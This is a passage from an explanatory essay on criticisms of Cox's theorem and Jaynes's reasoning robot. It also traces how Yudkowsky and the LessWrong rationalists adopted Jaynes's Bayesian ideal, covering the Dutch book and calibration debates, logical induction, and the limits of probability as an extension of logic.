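Work on the gap continues. *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) objects that the density assumption excludes even a coin toss, and describes unfinished work that extends the idea of repetition beyond classical experiments. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) also builds on formal logic, and proves that ordinary probability measures obey its multiplication rule. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* still presents Cox's result as a proof of uniqueness. It names two key assumptions, that different routes agree and that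 a statement's probability is tied to that of its negation, but doesn't include density among them.

### Is one number enough?

These repairs all assume desideratum I, which represents a degree of belief by a single number. Suppose one urn holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones, while another holds 100 balls that are either all black or all white. The robot gives probability 1/2 to drawing black from either urn, although it knows far more about the first. Critics of this desideratum want a representation that shows the amount of evidence as well as its balance.

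In the statistician Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, belief in A and belief in not-A can add up to less than 1. Terenin and Draper describe the theory as measuring uncertainty with intervals instead of unique numbers. According to Van Horn, Shafer objects to Cox's rules for "not" and "and" as well as to the use of real numbers. The rule for "not" requires belief in not-A to be a function S of belief in A. In Shafer's theory, zero belief in A may go with zero belief in not-A, if there is no evidence, or with full belief in not-A, if the evidence refutes A, so no such function exists.

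*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) takes a similar position using two numbers, possibility and necessity, and reserves probability for cases where they are equal. However, its axioms force every proposition's possibility to be 0 or 1. They make the possibility of not-A depend on that of A, and if one is fully possible, the other must have possibility 0. "A or not-A" must be fully possible, and its possibility is the larger of the two values, so either A or not-A must have possibility 1 and the other 0. *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (2026) uses complex numbers instead of real ones to cover the quasi-probabilities of quantum mechanics.

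Jaynes defends desideratum I in chapter 1, where he says that he sees no possibility of a consistent theory without some equivalent of it, and refers readers to Appendix A for the argument. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) gives the usual form of the argument, which is that if we can compare the plausibility of any two propositions, and the comparisons are transitive, then we can represent plausibilities by numbers. This is true for a finite list of propositions, since we can rank them and number the ranks. But it assumes that we can always make the comparison, which the critics deny. Halpern notes that Jaynes himself accepts lattices, in which some plausibilities are not comparable, as a possibly reasonable alternative in Appendix A.

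The other reply, in chapter 18, is that the robot can represent the amount of evidence without a second kind of number. Jaynes introduces a proposition A_p for each value of p, defined so that the probability of A is p if A_p is true, whatever else the robot knows. The robot spreads its probability over these propositions, and its ordinary probability for A is the average:

p(A|E) = ∫ p f(p|E) dp

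Here f(p|E) describes how the robot's probability is spread over the values of p, given evidence E. For the mixed urn, all of it is at p = 1/2. For the other urn, half is at p = 0 and half at p = 1. The average of p is 1/2 for both urns. But if the robot draws a black ball and puts it back, its probability of drawing black next stays at 1/2 for the mixed urn and rises to 1 for the other.

The robot's state of knowledge therefore contains more than its probability for A, so the charge that it cannot tell the two urns apart fails. The reply is less effective against people who think scanty evidence justifies no exact number, because the robot still has to choose a precise f. With almost no evidence, that choice is as hard to defend as a precise probability for A. Van Horn's 2017 theorem offers a different answer by deriving, rather than assuming, that all plausibilities can be compared. A critic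 can still reject his condition that all the evidence fits into the premise.

### Propositions that are neither true nor false

Terenin and Draper report that the philosopher Mark Colyvan objects to Cox's proof because it needs the law of the excluded middle, which holds that either a proposition or its negation is true. The rule for "not" relies on this law when it treats a double negation as equivalent to the original proposition. Some logics do not allow that step, and borderline cases such as "this man is tall" are a common reason for doubting the law.

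Jaynes says he gives arguments in Appendix A that logics with more than two truth values add nothing useful. Either such a logic is equivalent to two-valued logic applied to a larger set of propositions, or it is inconsistent. He calls this a conjecture that fits his experience. For vague statements, the larger set might contain exact claims about the man's height. Replacing a vague statement with exact ones may be good advice to a scientist, but it doesn't assign the vague statement a plausibility. Colyvan's objection therefore limits what the theorem covers, but does not undermine the result for the definite propositions to which Jaynes confined his robot.

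### Where should the robot start?

Even a perfect derivation of the rules would not determine the starting probabilities. If the robot knows nothing about a ball's colour, the principle of indifference gives red a probability of 1/2 when the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but 1/3 when they are "red", "blue" and "green".

On Jaynes's account, these are two different states of knowledge. Desideratum IIIc requires equal probabilities only if swapping the labels leaves the robot's information unchanged. A robot that knows that "not red" covers both blue and green has information that distinguishes it from "red", so the robot must not give them 1/2 each. This removes the contradiction, but a person who has no idea how many colours there are must still choose a list of alternatives before they can apply the principle.

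Continuous quantities make the difficulty worse. A square tile has sides of up to 2 metres. If all lengths are equally probable, the chance that the side is under 1 metre is 1/2. If all areas up to 4 square metres are equally probable, that chance is 1/4. In chapter 12, Jaynes asks which changes to the problem would leave the robot's knowledge as it was. If the robot has no idea of the scale, switching from metres to feet should make no difference, and this forces the probability density to be proportional to 1/x. The same form then holds for lengths and areas, so the conflict disappears. But this density adds up to infinity over all positive lengths, not 1. To get usable probabilities, the robot needs a smallest and a largest length, which can't be derived from invariance under a change of units.

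When the robot has some information, chapter 11 offers the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, and the robot chooses the most even set that agrees with what it knows. If it knows only a list of n alternatives, each gets probability 1/n, as before. If instead it knows that a die's average score is 4.5, not the usual 3.5, the probabilities rise from about 0.05 for a one to about 0.35 for a six. The principle is a clear way to use an average without adding anything else, but it still needs a list of alternatives, so it cannot determine whether the robot should list two colours or three.

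Jaynes writes that anyone who has the robot's information and reaches a different conclusion must be violating one of the desiderata. That is true only if the information determines the starting probabilities in every problem. He proves this for symmetrical cases, such as drawing from an urn, but leaves the general problem open. Where the evidence lacks such symmetry, two careful people could therefore start from different probabilities without breaking any rule he has derived.

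Infinite lists make it hard to satisfy all the desiderata at once. The whole numbers cannot all have the same real-number probability, because the total would be zero if that probability were zero and infinite if it were larger. Jaynes starts from finite lists and lets them grow, and accepts that the probability of an even number then depends on how they grow. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* keeps the equal treatment by allowing its measure of evidence to be infinite or infinitesimal, and so gives up desideratum I's requirement of real numbers.

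## How the robot became the rationalists' model of an ideal mind

Jaynes's book gained an audience outside statistics through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. His essays, the Sequences, helped establish LessWrong, an online forum whose members often call themselves rationalists. Many of them treat Bayesian updating as the standard for judging how well any mind works, human or artificial. Yudkowsky learned part of this view from Jaynes, but other parts only resemble Jaynes's ideas, and some don't follow from the robot and need other arguments.

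### What Yudkowsky credits to Jaynes

Yudkowsky's 2005 essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* cites the 1996 draft of Jaynes's book for the point that the theorems of Bayesian probability follow inevitably from their axioms. The essay also contains an argument in Jaynes's style, which Yudkowsky attributes to Bayesians in general. Like Jaynes's argument from the associativity equation, it arrives at a formula by requiring two ways of calculating to give the same result. A light flashes red, green or blue, and a forecaster earns a score that depends on the probability they gave to the colour that appeared. The total for two flashes must be the same whether we score them one at a time or as a single prediction. Suppose the forecaster gives green 0.6 on the first flash and, if green appears, gives blue 0.25 on the second. The product rule gives the pair a probability of 0.15,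 so the score for 0.15 must equal the scores for 0.6 and 0.25 added together. A logarithmic score meets this requirement because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that he had used Bayes's theorem as one handy tool among many until Jaynes's book persuaded him that probability theory was "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox". He concluded that anyone who approximates these rules does less well than they could, even when the approximation is necessary. He then applied the same standard to his own subject, the design of an artificial intelligence that would be safe for humanity. He threw out his earlier theories because they had merely seemed like good ideas, and resolved to accept a design only if he understood why nothing else would work. In *The Level Above Mine*, he writes that he hopes to master artificial intelligence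 as thoroughly as Jaynes had mastered probability. Both posts apply Jaynes's ideal of a uniquely correct method to a field that had no equivalent of Cox's theorem, but they contain no new argument for the robot's rules.

Yudkowsky also adopted Jaynes's policy on infinite sets, and uses it to resolve paradoxes. *Trust in Bayes* (2008) uses one of Jaynes's examples, a rectangular array with columns numbered i and rows numbered j. We pick a cell at random and ask how probable it is that i is smaller than j. In an array 5 cells wide and 7 tall, the answer is 4/7. In an infinite array, every row has only finitely many cells where i is smaller, which suggests a probability of 0. But every column has only finitely many cells where it isn't, which suggests 1. The conflict disappears if we treat the infinite array as the limit of a growing finite one, because the answer then depends on how the array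 grows. The probability approaches 1/2 if the array stays square, and 3/4 if it stays twice as tall as it is wide.

### The coin that has already landed

Jaynes coined the term "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating something in our minds as a property of the world. He recalled that various arguments had vaguely troubled him for 40 years before he saw, in late 1987, that they shared this error. People may mistake their imagination for reality, as when they invented gods to control the weather, or mistake their ignorance for a fact about nature, as when they conclude that an event has no cause because they don't know one. He accused quantum physicists of the second mistake. He also objected to statisticians who spoke of "random" data as if randomness were a physical property like mass.

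Yudkowsky (2016), in *Subjective probability*, explains the idea with a coin that you flip and slap against your wrist without looking. It has already landed heads or tails, yet you still give heads a probability of 1/2. That number must describe your information, since the coin itself isn't half heads. If a friend peeks and sees tails, her probability for heads drops to 0 while yours stays at 1/2, although nothing has happened to the coin. LessWrong's *Mind projection* compares the mind projection fallacy to thinking you can fold up a territory and put it in your pocket because you can do that with a map.

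In *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky supposes that you know the coin is biased but not which way. Someone who defines probability by long-run frequency will say that the probability of heads can't be 1/2. Yudkowsky still assigns it 1/2 because your information doesn't favour either side, as desideratum IIIc also requires.

He then considers two cards drawn from a pack that contains only the aces and twos of hearts and spades. If you ask whether the holder has at least one ace and hear "yes", the probability of a pair of aces is 1/5. If you ask whether they have the ace of spades and hear "yes", it is 1/3. The probabilities differ because the first answer eliminates one of the six possible hands and the second eliminates three. The difference looks paradoxical because any ace they hold must be a heart or a spade.

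Yudkowsky recalls in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* that Jaynes once called himself a "subjective-objective" Bayesian. The label suits a robot whose probabilities depend on what it knows but not on what it would like to be true. *Where is the Randomness?* (2025) defends the same view and concludes that experiments cannot discover an event's probability, just as studying a pie cannot reveal how much someone likes it. This is correct for the robot's probability, but an experiment can measure how often a coin lands heads, and that frequency will often be the robot's best guide.

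Yudkowsky extends the fallacy beyond probability in *Mind Projection Fallacy*. His example is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which an alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treats attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking. Yudkowsky presents this as a generalisation of Jaynes, though Jaynes had already found the error in "every area where people try to think".

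The unseen coin shows only that some probabilities describe information. Many physicists think that a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next hour is real, and that no hidden cause determines whether it will decay. Jaynes replied that an experiment can fail to find a cause but can't prove that none exists. His reply keeps his position possible, but it doesn't show that such causes exist.

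### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky makes his main use of Cox's theorem in *Beautiful Probability*, which opens with a complaint by Jaynes. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned to stop at 100, while the other planned to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60% and happened to stop at the same number. Under traditional tests, one result may be significant and the other not, because the second plan could have ended with different data. The tests depend on the plan because a researcher who can stop whenever the results look good will mislead people more often.

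Jaynes and Yudkowsky think the two results are equally strong evidence. If the true cure rate is r, any particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures has probability r^70 × (1 − r)^30 under either plan. In both hospitals, the data are therefore about 8.7 times as probable if the rate is 70% as if it is 60%. A robot with the same prior information about both hospitals must reach the same conclusion about each.

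Yudkowsky generalizes from this case to a contrast between tools, which people choose to suit the occasion, and laws, which hold whether or not anyone can use them directly. He cites Cox's theorem to argue that any method that isn't Bayesian must fail some test of consistency, and adds that an approximation works "to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation". Cox's theorem supports the claim about consistency, given the assumptions that Halpern and others identified, but not the claim about approximations, because it describes only reasoners that meet its requirements exactly.

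LessWrong readers disagreed about how much Jaynes had proved. In the comments on *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Larry D'Anna called the first two chapters of Jaynes's book "wretchedly awful" and said he knew of no full statement of Cox's theorem that came close to Yudkowsky's description of "The Rules". In 2010, more than 80 readers expressed interest in a club to study the book. One member proved a step that Jaynes leaves out of his derivation of the product rule, and others discussed Halpern's criticism and Van Horn's response. The organiser admitted to not following all the mathematics in chapter 2, and two later reviewers of the book said much the same. LessWrong's *ET Jaynes* page lists later posts on the book, including questions about whether Halpern refuted Cox's theorem and whether Van Horn repaired it.

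### From a robot that infers to an agent that chooses

Jaynes's robot has no wishes, so it can't make decisions without a loss function, which specifies how bad each possible mistake would be. Jaynes treats decisions separately from inference, and one section of his book is headed "Decision theory is not fundamental". Suppose the robot tells the policeman that the masked man is a thief with probability 0.99. If arresting an innocent man is ten times as bad as letting a thief go, the policeman should arrest the man, because the probability is above the threshold of about 0.91. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold rises to about 0.999 and the policeman should wait.

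Yudkowsky's ideal mind has its own preferences. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he calls expected utility and probability "a package deal", but Cox's theorem supports only the use of probabilities.

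The usual arguments for having probabilities and maximising expected utility start from choices, and they don't determine what anyone should want. The Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to Frank Ramsey, concerns bets that guarantee a loss. Someone whose probabilities for rain and no rain add up to more than 1 might pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. They have then paid £1.20 for a certain £1. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that starts from preferences between actions. If a person's preferences meet certain axioms, they choose as if they had one set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility.

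*Trust in Bayes* discusses a case in which betting losses are harder to interpret. The philosopher Vann McGee imagines a series of bets on when a fair coin will first land tails. The first bet loses 1 unit of utility if the first tails comes on the first toss and wins 3 if it comes on the second. The next bet loses 4 if it comes on the second toss and wins 9 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each bet looks favourable on its own, but anyone who takes them all loses 1 unit no matter which toss first lands tails. McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must have an upper limit.

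Yudkowsky rejected this conclusion. He wrote that Jaynes would not have allowed the infinite series at all, but Yudkowsky himself accepted that he might live in an infinite universe. In his view, the right choice for infinitely many bets need not be the limit of the right choices for finite numbers of them. Neel Krishnaswami objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was now accepting Dutch books as rational. The objection has some force, because if a sure loss doesn't prove irrationality in the infinite case, Yudkowsky needs a reason, beyond the loss itself, why it does in finite cases.

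### A billion combinations

An exact calculation over 30 yes-or-no propositions may need a probability for each of the 2^30, or about a billion, combinations of true and false. For 60 propositions, there are about a billion billion combinations. Shortcuts exist when many of the propositions are unrelated. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in networks of related propositions is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works for every network. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended the result to approximate answers in 1993.

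Yudkowsky concedes in *Beautiful Probability* that people often can't do the exact calculation. He compares the ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine that no real engine can exceed in efficiency. Nobody can put one in a car, but engineers who understand it know what limits their own engines. Will Pearson objected in the comments on *My Bayesian Enlightenment* that someone could starve while calculating which food was most nutritious. Another commenter, Phil, described a method for predicting what newly discovered genes do. Its designers treated two pieces of evidence as unrelated because the full calculation was too difficult, and Phil saw no reason to criticize them for this.

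These objections count against imitating the robot's procedure. They count less against using the robot as a standard for what answer the evidence supports. *The Bayesian Mindset* makes a similar distinction for decisions. The theorems require people to act as if they were maximising expected value, but not to write the numbers down. Writing numbers down doesn't make someone Bayesian, either. *Technical Explanation* makes fun of Spock in *Star Trek* for giving the ship a 2.837% chance of survival in the kind of situation it survives nine times out of ten.

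The Carnot comparison still overstates what Cox's theorem provides. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work, so one that turns 30% into work reaches three-fifths of the limit. Cox's theorem provides no similar scale for measuring how close a reasoner is to being consistent.

### Consistent but wrong

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* bases its argument on this weakness and challenges the idea that consistency should matter more than getting closer to the truth. A reasoner who follows the rules approximately still breaks them, and a clever enough bookmaker can exploit the errors. But suppose it rains nine days out of ten in a town, and one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.01 and no rain 0.99, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.15. Only the first forecaster obeys the sum rule, but the second is more useful to anyone deciding whether to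 carry an umbrella.

The post also disputes one of Yudkowsky's examples. *Beautiful Probability* explains linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, as a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior. Ordinary regression is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over repeated samples. According to the post, no prior whose probabilities add up to 1 can produce such an estimate, although a very wide uniform prior comes close. A Bayesian can recover the formula by treating regression as the limit of wider and wider priors, but this doesn't explain why anyone would believe such a prior.

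Another complaint in the post is that strict Bayesians of Jaynes's time opposed assigning patients to treatments at random, which researchers now prefer. Jaynes's own chapter on orthodox statistics has a section called "The folly of randomization". In this case, looking for the Bayesian answer led people away from a method that works.

The post presents the complete class theorems as the best argument for Bayesian methods. Roughly, these theorems show that under certain conditions, every way of making decisions has a Bayesian alternative, or a limit of Bayesian methods, that does at least as well whatever the truth is. But the proofs don't require the prior to reflect what anyone knows. The theorems therefore support using Bayesian formulas without supporting desideratum IIIb, which requires the robot to use all its relevant evidence.

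In *Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky asks that people be calibrated as well as consistent, meaning that things they call 98% probable should happen about 98% of the time. Someone who says "98%" a thousand times and is wrong only five times should have said "99.5%". Jaynes's desiderata don't require this, and in *Probability Theory as Logic* he calls long-run performance a "lesser problem" than making the best estimate in each case.

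Consistency does not guarantee calibration, because even a badly mistaken Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. A defender in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* asked why a prior that captured all your information would be far from the truth. The post's author answered that no theorem guarantees it will be close. The defender also suggested that Bayesian reasoning might be a special case of a wider law that includes calibration, which is reasonable but gives up the claim that Bayesian reasoning is itself the law.

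### Doubt about mathematics

The robot must give logically equivalent propositions the same probability. This makes it logically omniscient, because every theorem is equivalent, given the axioms, to a statement that is certain, so the robot must be certain of every theorem. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π might sensibly give a probability of 1/10 to its being a 7, but the robot must give 0 or 1, since the definition of π already determines the digit. Its rules don't cover someone who knows the definition but hasn't done the calculation, or a mathematician who doubts an unproved theorem. More computing power would let a machine settle more of these questions, but the rules still wouldn't cover what it should believe before it settles them.

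Scott Garrabrant and colleagues addressed this problem in *Logical Induction* (2016), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their reasoner gives each mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner revises its prices each day while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The prices must prevent any trader with a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, but they need not be consistent on any particular day.

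Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner's prices settle over time, and that the final prices obey the rules of probability. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the reasoner learns to price them close to 1, often long before it could prove them. If no fast strategy can find a pattern in a series of digits, the reasoner's price for "the next digit is a 7" approaches 1/10.

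Logical induction thus requires the reasoner only to approach consistency over time, whereas Jaynes required it from the start. The idea comes from the Dutch book argument rather than Cox's theorem, since it limits who can profit from the reasoner's mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the requirement, but it is far too slow for practical use. They explained how doubt about mathematics can be reasonable, but they did not make the ideal easier to follow.

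### "For all" and "there is"

David Chapman, a writer who trained in artificial intelligence, makes a different objection in *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic*. Jaynes describes probability as an extension of logic, but Chapman argues that it extends only propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words like "and" and "not". Predicate logic also handles "for all" and "there is". With it, we can infer from "everyone has a mother" and "Ann is a person" that Ann has a mother. For the robot, these are just three propositions, A, B and C. Its rules don't show that C follows from A and B, so its designers must supply that information, and do so again for every other person.

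Jaynes begins his book by crediting Aristotle with the view that all deductive reasoning comes down to repeated use of the two strong syllogisms. This view has no separate treatment of "for all". Jaynes's policy of starting with finite sets partly solves this problem, because "everyone in this room has a mother" is equivalent to a long list of statements joined by "and". But the robot's designers have to know who is in the room, and many scientific laws cover cases that nobody could list.

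One reply on LessWrong was that we use predicate logic to build mathematical models and probability to decide how much to believe each one. This division is sensible, but it concedes Chapman's main point, since building a model is also reasoning and Cox's theorem doesn't cover it. Predicate logic and probability can be combined. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed how to assign probabilities to sentences that contain "for all" and "there is", and Garrabrant's reasoner sets prices for such sentences too. Both needed assumptions beyond those Jaynes gave his robot.
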